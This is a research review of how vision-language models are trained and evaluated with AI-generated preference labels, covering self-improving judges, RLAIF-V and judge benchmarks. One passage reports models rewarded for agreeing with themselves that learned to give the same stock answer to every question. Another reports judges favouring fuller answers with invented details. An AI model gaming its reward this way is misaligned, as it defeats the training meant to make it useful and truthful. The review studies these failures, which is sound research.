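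In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Meta went further and trained the labeler itself. They started with Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model, and 100,000 prompts from an existing training collection. They built pairs of answers in which they assumed they knew which was better, so they could check the labeler's judgments without asking people.

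For open questions, such as requests for a description, the base model writes two answers, then changes one or two details in one of them while keeping its length and style. The altered answer counts as worse. For questions with a short answer, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers are identical, the most frequent answer counts as better and a randomly chosen different answer as worse.

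The judge then compares the two answers and explains its verdict. Lin and colleagues present each pair in both orders and keep it only if the judge picks the supposedly better answer both times, which removes verdicts that depend on the order. They fine-tune the judge on the explanations and verdicts that pass. The new judge then assesses the pairs again, and the process repeats for four rounds. The share of data that passed rose from 19% to 43%.

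A published example illustrates the intended improvement. A double-decker bus is blue in one description and red in another. After the first round, the judge called both descriptions accurate and chose the red one because it was more detailed. After the third, it rejected the blue one, citing the colour error as a reason.

The table shows the judge's accuracy on two collections of answer pairs, VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. The hallucination column covers a subset of VL-RewardBench, and the safety column covers a subset of Multimodal RewardBench.

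| Round | VL-RewardBench | Hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.383 | 0.304 | 0.499 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.362 | 0.519 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.426 | 0.538 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.329 |

The judge's score on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.383 to 0.538 (the abstract gives 0.51). This put it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) and the 90-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 (0.539), but still below GPT-4o (0.624). All three models date from 2024. But the improvement was uneven. Lin and colleagues describe the hallucination gains as monotonic, yet accuracy on hallucination rose to 0.529, fell to 0.426 and rose again to 0.514. The safety score barely changed, which they attribute to the lack of harmful content in the constructed pairs.

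Choosing at random between two answers would score about 0.5, so the judge started well below chance on VL-RewardBench and ended slightly above it. On safety it stayed far below chance, so either it usually picks the worse answer or it often fails to give a usable verdict.

Lin and colleagues repeated the cycle until accuracy on one of the two benchmarks levelled off. Using test data to help choose which judge to report makes the final figures somewhat optimistic. VL-RewardBench accuracy fell by 0.033 in one round and rose by 0.050 in the next, so stopping a round earlier would have given a noticeably worse result. They also didn't use the judge to train another model, so the study shows that the judge's verdicts on benchmarks improved, but not that it produces better training data.

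The method takes only roughly 400 hours on H100 processors. Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent human annotation would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which seems high for 100,000 prompts. Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents per comparison for LLaVA-RLHF. At that rate, one comparison for each prompt would cost $30,000, although annotators who also had to write out their reasons would charge more.

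### How a majority can confirm a shared mistake

Neither way of constructing pairs guarantees that the answer treated as better is right. The unaltered description may contain hallucinations, and changing a false detail could correct it. For short answers, the one treated as better is the one the model gives most often, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong, especially where the model performs poorly.

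Voting helps if the model's mistakes vary. If it reads a clock correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives a different wrong time in each attempt, the correct time will usually win. But if it confuses the two hands in 60% of its attempts and always arrives at the same wrong time, that time wins outright in 72% of votes among 16 answers and ties in another 14%. With 100 answers, it wins in about 97% of votes. When the wrong time wins, the correct time becomes the rejected answer because it is the only alternative.

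The judge's filter is unlikely to catch this error, because the judge started as a copy of the model that misread the clock. If the judge also confuses the hands, its verdict matches the false label and the pair goes into the training data. If it reads the clock correctly, the filter drops the pair, so the judge isn't trained on it.

Despite this risk, majority votes produced a better judge than the datasets' correct answers did. The advantage averaged 8.6% on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on the visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench. Part of it came from having more data, because more of the voted pairs passed the filter, but some remained when Lin and colleagues used equal amounts. They suspect that correct verdicts often come with poor reasoning. In one case, the judge chose the correct transcription of a number because it included a description of the font, and missed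 the extra digit in the other transcription. This example shows why correct answers are not sufficient, but not why majority votes should work better.

Voting has worked less well for training models to answer than for training them to judge. *EvoLMM* (2025) reports that rewarding a vision-language model only when its sampled answers match exactly raised its scores by just 0.3% to 0.6% and sometimes lowered them. A graded reward for partial agreement worked better. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) reports that majority voting amplifies whichever answer gains an early lead, until the model hardly explores alternatives. Its remedy is a frozen judge that adjusts the scores within fixed limits, a role similar to CLIP's in calibrated self-rewarding.

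### When further rounds stop helping

In most of these loops, the first round brings the largest gain and later rounds add less and less. *VisPlay* (2025) trains a vision-language model on questions the system generates about images. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 30.61 to 44.16 in the first round and reached 47.27 by the third, so the first round brought about four fifths of the gain.

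*VICO* (2026) repeated the cycle until the gains stopped. One model rewrites visual tasks and earns the highest reward when a second model solves them about half the time. The second model's gains over five rounds were 8.34, 2.26, 0.97, 0.65 and -0.18. As the second model improved, the first produced fewer and fewer tasks of suitable difficulty. *VICO* treats this as saturation rather than a failure of training because performance levels off instead of dropping suddenly.

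Collapse is the more serious possibility, and most of the evidence for it comes from text-only models. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which repeated training improved the measured score while answers became less varied and the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. In an extreme case, models rewarded for agreeing with themselves learned to give the same stock answer to every question. A majority vote can't detect this, because every sample agrees. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that gains in several such projects stalled or reversed over many rounds, and that there is still no unified explanation.

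A loss of variety would be a particular problem for preference training, which needs answers that differ in accuracy. The loops for vision-language models described here are too short to rule out such a loss. RLAIF-V ran for four rounds, calibrated self-rewarding for five and the online self-calibration of Chen and colleagues for three. None of them collapsed, and all included something that training could not change, such as a frozen labeler, CLIP or the COCO annotations.

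*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for systems that learn to reason about images. When the evaluator is tied to the model being trained, the limiting factor is the evaluator's accuracy during training rather than the accuracy it could reach in principle.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves, for text-only models under certain assumptions, that repeated self-rewarding steadily improves performance. The error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof relies on each round making the model more internally consistent. Consistency isn't enough for a vision-language model, because it can misread images the same way every time, for example by confusing the hands of a clock.

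## Do models trained on AI labels match those trained on human labels?

Among models from 2023 and 2024, the strongest open ones trained on AI labels hallucinated less than the two standard ones trained on human labels. The table below shows the comparison by Yu and colleagues in the published version of RLAIF-V (June 2025). MHumanEval relies on human raters. MMStar tests general ability with 1,500 questions from six older benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4 judged a model's answers more trustworthy than GPT-4V's, and how often it judged them better overall, on the 99 development questions of RefoMB. GPT-4V scores 50% on both measures by definition.

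| Model | Base model and size | Labeler | Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination | AMBER accuracy | MMStar | RefoMB, trustworthy / overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA, 13B | People | 38.1% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 34.2 | 26.3% / 17.2% |
| RLHF-V | Muffin, 13B | People | 12.2% | 55.5% | 72.6% | 33.2 | 41.4% / 17.7% |
| Silkie | Qwen-VL-Chat, 10B | GPT-4V | 27.1% | 54.1% | 82.2% | 33.6 | 38.9% / 21.2% |
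| RLAIF-V 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 10.5% | 44.5% | 76.8% | 35.4 | 47.2% / 22.5% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | OmniLMM, 12B | OmniLMM itself | 4.5% | 35.6% | 88.0% | 40.9 | 58.1% / 28.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34B | None | 12.6% | 53.4% | 81.4% | 51.6 | 44.4% / 35.4% |
| GPT-4V | Unknown | Unknown | 13.6% | 45.9% | 83.4% | 50.4 | 50% / 50% |

Qwen-VL-Chat's 10 billion parameters include its image encoder; the language model alone has about 7 billion. The first preprint of RLAIF-V reported that OmniLMM's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 12.2% to 3.3%, but the published version reports a fall from 19.4% to 4.5%.

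### A student that hallucinates less than its labeler

The 7-billion-parameter model mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 10.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.6% for LLaVA-NeXT, the much larger model that labelled its training data. Human raters found hallucinations in 44.5% of the smaller model's answers and 53.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's. The smaller model could do better because LLaVA-NeXT only checked single claims when it labelled the data. LLaVA-NeXT was never trained on those labels, so its own descriptions kept the kinds of error that the smaller model was trained to avoid.

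The student remained less accurate than its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT, on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, which resemble the ones LLaVA-NeXT answered as a labeler. The student got 76.8% right and LLaVA-NeXT got 81.4%. On MMStar, the student scored 35.4, only slightly above the 33.3 of LLaVA-1.5 without this training and far below LLaVA-NeXT's 51.6. Training seems to have changed which claims the student makes more than it improved the student's perception or reasoning.

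The student's lead is also less certain than its shortfalls, such as the 16-point deficit on MMStar, which is far too large to be due to chance. On Object HalBench, the lead is about six descriptions, if the test used the usual 300. On MHumanEval, it is 13 answers out of 146, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight if the two sets of answers were independent. But the student also hallucinated slightly less on MMHal-Bench (32.3% against 34.4%) and did better on trustworthiness in RefoMB, so a small real lead is likely.

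The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on its own labels, without a stronger labeler, yet human raters found hallucinations in 35.6% of its answers, compared with 45.9% of GPT-4V's. That is a difference of 15 answers, which chance would produce about one time in fourteen. The model also did better than GPT-4V on Object HalBench, where 4.5% of its descriptions included a false object, compared with 13.6% of GPT-4V's. It did worse on MMHal-Bench, where it hallucinated in 32.3% of answers and GPT-4V in 28.1%. Little of its lead on AMBER comes from AI feedback, because OmniLMM already scored 86.5% before this training, three points more than GPT-4V.

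### More truthful but less useful

The same 12-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness in 58.1% of comparisons but won only 28.3% overall. Its overall verdict must therefore have been worse than its trustworthiness verdict on at least about 30 of the 99 questions. Similarly, LLaVA-NeXT was less trustworthy than the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its labels, but it won 35.4% of the overall comparisons, while that model won 22.5%.

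One RefoMB image shows three pupils at a blackboard with the sums 3 × 3, 7 × 2 and 11 − 2, and one of the instructions is to solve the problem shown. The answer "Three children are writing sums on a blackboard" is accurate but unhelpful, while "9, 14 and 8" gets two of the three results right. Counting false claims would rank the first answer higher, although most people would prefer the second.

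A model can become more truthful without new knowledge, by dropping claims it is unsure of. To become more useful, it may have to read small print, do arithmetic or recognise a landmark. Preference pairs made from its own answers can teach these skills only if some of those answers are already correct and the labeler identifies them as correct. The results by type of question fit this explanation. On RefoMB's 261 test questions, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% for trustworthiness but only 26.5% overall on questions about fine visual detail. On creative tasks, such as writing a story about the picture, it scored 54.0% and 18.7%. On reading text in the image, it scored low on both measures, with 32.1% and 16.7%.

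Yu and colleagues conclude that their method reduces hallucination without sacrificing performance on other tasks, citing small gains on MMStar for the latter. Xiong and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model on more benchmarks and found losses. Its MME perception score was 1362.7, against 1510.7 for the original LLaVA-1.5, and its cognition score was 302.9, against 348.2. On MM-Vet it fell from 31.1 to 26.7, but on LLaVA-Bench, which tests open conversation, it rose from 63.4 to 72.7. Part of the MME loss may come from bias, because MME uses yes-or-no questions and the model seems to answer too often that an object is absent.

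### How RefoMB uses human work

Yu and colleagues built RefoMB because they considered existing tests too narrow or too dependent on manual labelling. It has 120 images with three instructions each. About two thirds of the instructions concern perception, including reading text and creative writing, and the rest require reasoning. GPT-4 receives a written description of the image, the instruction and two answers, one of them from GPT-4V. In the prompt, Yu and colleagues promise GPT-4 a $100,000 tip for every additional hallucination it finds. GPT-4 counts the hallucinations in each answer, judges how helpful the answer is, and picks a winner or declares a tie.

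GPT-4 judges the answers against a written description of the image and never sees the image itself. GPT-4V could have judged the answers directly, but Yu and colleagues found that it hallucinated too much and repeatedly misjudged which objects were present and how many. They needed a reference more reliable than any available model, so they had people correct and verify the descriptions. GPT-4V first described each image in response to six prompts, and GPT-4 merged the results into a draft. Annotators then corrected errors and added missing details, and at least two graduate students verified each description. Every description went through at least three rounds of changes, and the final versions average 706 words.

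These references may still favour GPT-4V. If GPT-4V misread something and the annotators missed it, GPT-4 judged GPT-4V's own answers against a reference containing the same mistake. The prompt also states that the description covers everything in the picture, so GPT-4 can count a true detail as a hallucination if the description omits it. A detail that GPT-4V overlooked in six attempts is unlikely to appear in its answer, but another model might mention it and lose. The trustworthiness results for RLAIF-V may therefore be slightly too low.

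Yu and colleagues tested the judge by showing annotators 100 of its verdicts. The annotators agreed with 96, compared with 85 out of 100 for MMHal-Bench, whose references contain less information. People may accept a verdict more readily when they see it before forming their own, but that would apply to both benchmarks.

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) noticed that MMHal-Bench sometimes penalised correct answers for including more detail than its references. They gave the image to a newer judge, GPT-4o, and found that its ratings reflected real hallucinations better when compared with human judgements. The amount of human work a test needs therefore depends on how accurately the judge interprets images. Human references can also be wrong. When Amirloo and colleagues examined 100 supposed errors on POPE, they found that the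 reference answer was incorrect or disputable in up to 20 of them.

RLAIF-V's training needs no human preference labels, but evaluating the trained model still depends on human work, both on RefoMB and on the older benchmarks. This work is much less than labelling a training set, since RefoMB's 120 reference descriptions can be used to test any number of models. It also has to be more accurate, because an error in a reference description affects the results of every model tested.

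### Comparing human and AI labels on equal terms

RLAIF-V 7B beats both models trained on human labels, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, on every measure in the first table except AMBER accuracy, where LLaVA-RLHF is about three points ahead. But the three models also differ in their starting model and training data. LLaVA-RLHF started from an early LLaVA and used 10,000 comparisons of its own answers. RLHF-V started from Muffin and used 1,400 corrections. RLAIF-V started from LLaVA-1.5 and used 16,000 instructions over four rounds, with new answers each round.

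Comparing each model with its own base model partly controls for their different starting points. On MHumanEval, the share of answers with a hallucination fell by 34% relative to the base model for RLAIF-V 7B, 32% for RLAIF-V 12B, 26% for RLHF-V and 11% for Silkie. RLHF-V, which used 1,400 human corrections, came fairly close to the RLAIF-V models, which used far more AI feedback, although part of RLHF-V's improvement came from extra fine-tuning on VQAv2.

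Amirloo and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets. People corrected answers in RLHF-V, GPT-4V ranked answers in VLFeedback, and GPT-4V inserted errors into answers in POVID. The hallucination rating in the table comes from their version of MMHal-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, and higher is better. The last column shows the share of annotated objects that the model mentions in a description.

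| Training pairs | Hallucination rating | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V, human corrections | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7% |
| VLFeedback, GPT-4V rankings | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0% |
| POVID, errors inserted by GPT-4V | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8% |

The human corrections reduced hallucination most, but they were also the only data that made the model much less useful. Human labels can therefore reduce usefulness too, and the loss seems to occur with feedback that mainly penalizes false statements, whoever gives it. Li and colleagues concluded from their own comparison with RLHF-V that AI-labelled preferences bring broader improvements than human ones. These results are consistent with that conclusion but not with the stronger claim that AI labels are better, because the human data worked best on hallucination,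 the problem the human annotators were asked to fix.

The prompts and the answers still differ between these datasets. In another experiment, Amirloo and colleagues kept the prompts of RLHF-V but had the 7-billion-parameter model write new answers during training, which the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 then labelled. The hallucination rating was the same as with the human corrections (3.27 against 3.26), but the LLaVA-Bench score was 79.7 instead of 70.6. (The untrained model scored 79.0 in this experiment and 80.9 in the other, so gaps of about two points mean little.)

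Most of the nine-point advantage probably comes from the answers, not the labels. Amirloo and colleagues showed pairs from RLHF-V to the 34-billion-parameter labeler, which preferred the human-corrected answer 93.9% of the time. Relabelling the original dataset with it would therefore have changed about one label in sixteen. That seems unlikely to move the score by nine points, but training on the model's own answers might well do so.

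Models may not learn a human preference from human corrections. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on RLHF-V, and it picked the preferred answer in 86% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. On pairs from POVID it was right only 12% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. In RLHF-V the preferred answer is the one a person edited, while in POVID the edited answer is the rejected one. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to tell original answers from edited ones. A reward model trained on POVID made the opposite mistake and was right on only 24% of the RLHF-V pairs.

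### Changing the labeler and keeping the rest

Xiong and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the labeler alone. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024, on questions from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each question, a labeler selected the best and the worst, and the model was trained on these pairs with one pass of DPO. They ran three rounds with each labeler. One labeler was LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which had learned from human comparisons, and another was LLaVA-Critic, which had learned mostly from GPT-4o and GPT-4V. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also tried using LLaVA-OneVision itself, without further training, as the labeler.

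| Trained model | Labeler | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No preference training | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| 7B | Reward model from human labels | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| 7B | LLaVA-OneVision itself | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| 7B | LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |
| 72B | No preference training | 93.5 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.61 |
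| 72B | Reward model from human labels | 103.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.67 |
| 72B | LLaVA-Critic | 104.4 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.77 |

Training on LLaVA-Critic's labels gave better results than training on the human-trained reward model's labels on five of six tests for the smaller model and on all six for the larger one. The smaller model did better with the human-trained reward model only on MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucination. The differences between labelers are small compared with the gain from preference training. On WildVision, which imitates questions that users ask in an online arena, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 10 points with the human-trained labeler and 13 with LLaVA-Critic. It gained almost as much with no trained labeler as with LLaVA-Critic.

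The two reward models still differ in more than whether their labels came from humans or AI. The human-trained one dates from 2023, while LLaVA-Critic is built on LLaVA-OneVision and so started with better vision. LLaVA-Critic was also trained on 9,400 of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons, which make up much of the human-trained model's data, and on about 100,000 other examples. Its training data included grading prompts from four of the six tests. On LiveBench, which is not one of those four, LLaVA-Critic's lead was 1.4 points with the smaller model and 2.3 with the larger.

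A limited search found no study on images or video that collects human and AI labels for the same answers and then trains the same model on each set. The closest studies either compare only automatic labels or don't train a model on each set. *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (2024) ranks the same answers with its own automatic method and with GPT-4V, and reports better results from its own method. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares reward models trained on similar amounts of data labeled by three different models, using generated images. The reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels predicts human choices best. *SafeSora* (2024) compares GPT-4o's labels with crowdworkers' on generated videos, but measures only how often they agree. For text, Lee and colleagues ran the direct comparison in 2023 and found that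 neither kind of label produced better summaries.

Researchers comparing AI and human labels for images would have to decide what kind of human label to use. *Align Anything* (2024) reports 73.2% agreement on human preferences for text-only answers but 62.5% for answers about images. Agreement on images rose to 70.5% when annotators also described in words what was wrong with an answer. An AI labeler might therefore match quick human choices but fall short of those made with written critiques.

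### Results on stronger base models

Much of the evidence for large gains comes from LLaVA-1.5, which had a lot of room for improvement. Earlier work had found that the three preference datasets Amirloo and colleagues tested all improved LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet, but they found that none improved LLaVA-1.6, and more data generally pushed its score further below where it started. They suspect that the data lacks the specialised knowledge a stronger model would need to improve on this test. VaPR (2025) also produced smaller gains on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision is a counterexample, since it gained more on WildVision from LLaVA-Critic's labels than the smaller version did.

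Human labels have also produced gains on a newer model. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on their 120,000 human-labelled pairs, and report a 19.5% improvement in conversation and a 60% improvement in safety. Xiong and colleagues had used the same model with AI labels, but the two projects differ in their questions, the amount of data and the source of the answers. Zhang and colleagues' answers came from stronger models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, so the trained model could learn from those models' text as well as from the human rankings.

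More than 50 annotators worked on that project for two months, and each question that called for a long answer took them over eight minutes on average. Besides choosing between answers, they supplied a correct one when all the answers to a question were equally bad, and put errors into some when all were equally good, to create rejected answers. GPT-4o also contributed to the feedback by expanding the annotators' brief explanations into longer critiques. A reward model learned from these critiques, and its scores determined how much weight each human-labelled pair received in training.

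## How reliably do models judge answers about images?

To test a model as a judge, researchers give it pairs of answers to questions about images and count how often it picks the answer that people preferred. Choosing at random gets half of the pairs right. The score depends on the judge, which pairs the researchers kept, and how well people agree about them.

### The benchmarks and the people behind them

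VL-RewardBench, a widely used collection of such pairs, focuses on cases that are hard even for strong models and sorts them into general questions, hallucination and reasoning. Multimodal RewardBench covers more topics, including expert knowledge and safety. In both, the correct choice comes either from people or from an automatic check against a known solution.

Only one of the four tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, from December 2025, comes close to judging answers about images. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) describes the tasks, which have 1,000 pairs each. The closest is multimodal reasoning, while in the other three the judge compares generated images, edited images or conversations that mix text and pictures. The average over all four can therefore mislead anyone choosing a labeler for answers about images.

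Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, cite an accuracy of over 90% for people on this benchmark and 75 to 80% for the strongest model. The human figure is not specific to answers about images, and people often agree less than that. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, had nine doctoral students in computer science compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or the absence of hallucination. The students first labelled 20 practice examples and discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the main phase, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.718 on open-ended questions and 0.805 on reasoning problems. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

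$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both answers win equally often and ties are rare, these values mean that two students agreed about 85% and 90% of the time.

In Li and colleagues' check of VLFeedback, people agreed with each other on 76% of pairs, while *Align Anything* reports 62.5% agreement for answers about images. Part of the difference probably comes from whether raters judged a single criterion or gave an overall verdict, which leaves each person to weigh a missing detail against a false one.

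Benchmark builders also discard pairs on which people disagree. Multi-Crit kept a verdict only if all three annotators agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. In AI feedback, the labeler has to judge whatever pairs the trained model produces, including those on which people would disagree. But Multi-Crit also dropped every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed, so its pairs are harder than ordinary ones.

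### How model judges score

The table shows the accuracy of selected judges on VL-RewardBench, as listed in *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, April 2026). The last two rows are reward models, which are trained specifically to score answers.

| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
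| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.7% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 46.7% | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 21.8% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 20.1% | 57.1% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward, 7B | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
| VL-MDR, 7B | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

The category scores imply that about 60% of the pairs concern hallucination, so the overall figure depends mainly on that category. (Some papers instead average the three categories equally, which gives GPT-4o 62.4%.)

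Two of the small open models choose the correct answer in only about one in five hallucination pairs, far below chance. Unless many of their verdicts were unusable, these models systematically choose the answer with the hallucination, and reversing their choices would make them fairly good judges.

Training can correct this. VL-MDR starts from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL that scores 31.9%. Chen and colleagues trained it on about 321,000 preference pairs from seven datasets. People labelled some of these datasets, and models labelled others, including VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if three larger open models all agreed with its original label, which removed 22% of the pairs. The trained model outscores every proprietary model in their comparison, although those models date from 2024 and early 2025.

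Newer models do much better than GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The next table separates the reasoning task from the average of the three tasks that involve generated or edited images. The figures, from Kumar and colleagues, date from March 2026, so they leave out models released since.

| Judge | Reasoning about images | Generated or edited images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 50.0% | 62.0% |
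| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 75.2% |
| MJ1 | 76.4% | 77.3% |

GPT-4o, which supplied most of the judgements used to train LLaVA-Critic, does no better than chance on the reasoning pairs, while Gemini 3 Pro gets four out of five right. Conclusions about GPT-4o and its contemporaries therefore don't apply to the best judges of 2026. Open models without special training have improved less and remain close to chance on reasoning.

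On Multi-Crit's open-ended questions, GPT-5 picked the answer with fewer hallucinations 75.7% of the time, GPT-4o 65.8%, and the best open model, MiMo-VL-7B, 64.1%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 181 pairs, so each has a margin of error of six or seven points. LLaVA-Critic scored 29.8%, below the 43.1% of LLaVA-OneVision, the model it was built from. Its training on GPT-4o's overall verdicts evidently didn't teach it to spot hallucinations in hard pairs.

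Xiong and colleagues emphasise that even the best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended questions. That figure is low partly because each question has several criteria, 3.3 on average, and the judge must get all of them right. The model is right on 69.7% of single verdicts, so if its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right for about 30% of the questions.

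### Human checks in two evaluations of 2026

Benchmarks test judges on pairs chosen for the purpose, but researchers also use model judges to score other systems, and some check those scores against human judgments. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators on 1,499 model outputs in text, images, audio and video. Gemini checked each output against written criteria, while the annotators only decided whether it was correct. They agreed on 70.8% of outputs. Both accepted between 50% and 60% of the outputs, so they would agree about 50% of the time by chance.

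Agreement was 70.9% on text and lowest on images, at 66.5%. Some disagreements weren't the judge's mistake, because the request had several good answers and the written criteria allowed for only one. But when Patel and colleagues examined cases that the judge had passed and people had failed, most were edited pictures or videos that didn't stay true to the original. The judge had received the original and could have compared the two.

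*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between text and visual work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored files that AI agents had made for office tasks, reading some as text and viewing others, such as slides and spreadsheets, as page images. People then scored 24 files of each type. The rank correlation between the model's scores and theirs (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.79 for text and -0.26 for visual work.

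The visual figure comes from only 24 files, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.2, and the result doesn't show that the judge ranks visual work backwards. But even 0.2 would be far below the text result, which has a plausible range of about 0.5 to 0.9. The judge also gave visual work lower scores than people did, averaging 0.49 compared with their 0.67.

On a larger set of visual files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 over 1,428 cases. Agreement between models is weak evidence that either agrees with people, because the models may share an error. Researchers who filter preference pairs by having several models vote face the same problem. Office files differ from photographs, though, and scoring a spreadsheet's quality involves more than checking facts.

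### When the judge prefers the fuller answer

Informativeness bias could explain why some judges score below chance on hallucination. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a judge's systematic preference for the answer with more detail and explanation, even if the image contradicts it. In the paper's example, someone asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer explains that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the picture doesn't show the name.

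They first measured how much judges gain from the image at all:

$$\mathrm{IRS} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o judged 66.5% of answer pairs correctly with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, removing the image lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. Across six judges and both benchmarks, the largest drop was 4.0 points, and two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

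To measure the bias itself, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative. It saw only the question and the two answers, and its instructions were to ignore correctness. They then split the pairs according to whether people had preferred the fuller answer. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IB} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{fuller answer preferred}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{plainer answer preferred}}$$

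GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the fuller answer and 26.3% of those in which they preferred the plainer one. The difference, 59 points, measures its bias toward fuller answers; an unbiased judge would score about zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.6 points on the same benchmark.

The overall score hides this, because it depends on the mix of pairs. If people prefer the plainer answer in a share $s$ of the pairs, then

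$$\mathrm{Acc} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{fuller answer preferred}} - s \cdot \mathrm{IB}$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge is right on 85% of the pairs where the fuller answer is correct and 25% of those where it is wrong. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, where the fuller answer is wrong in 32% of the pairs by the measure above, this judge would score 85 − 0.32 × 60, or about 66%. If the fuller answer were wrong in half of the pairs, the same judge would score 55%. Real judges also fell to around 55% when Zou and colleagues balanced the benchmark this way.

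The 32% share also means that a rule of always picking the fuller answer would score 68% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. None of the eight judges tested scored that high under ordinary prompting. On such a benchmark, a judge that is unsure about the image can sensibly guess that the fuller answer is better. This preference does more harm when the aim is to reduce hallucination, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong.

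The measure has weaknesses. GPT-4o decided which answers were fuller, so its own bias may partly reflect its general taste in answers. This can't explain the whole effect, since Llama-3.2-90B and LLaVA-1.6-34B showed biases of 53 and 60 points. People may also prefer a plainer answer because it is concise rather than because the fuller one is false, in which case the judge's mistake has nothing to do with the image. The evidence that judges recognise the errors they overlook is a set of examples like the one about the park, not a measured rate.

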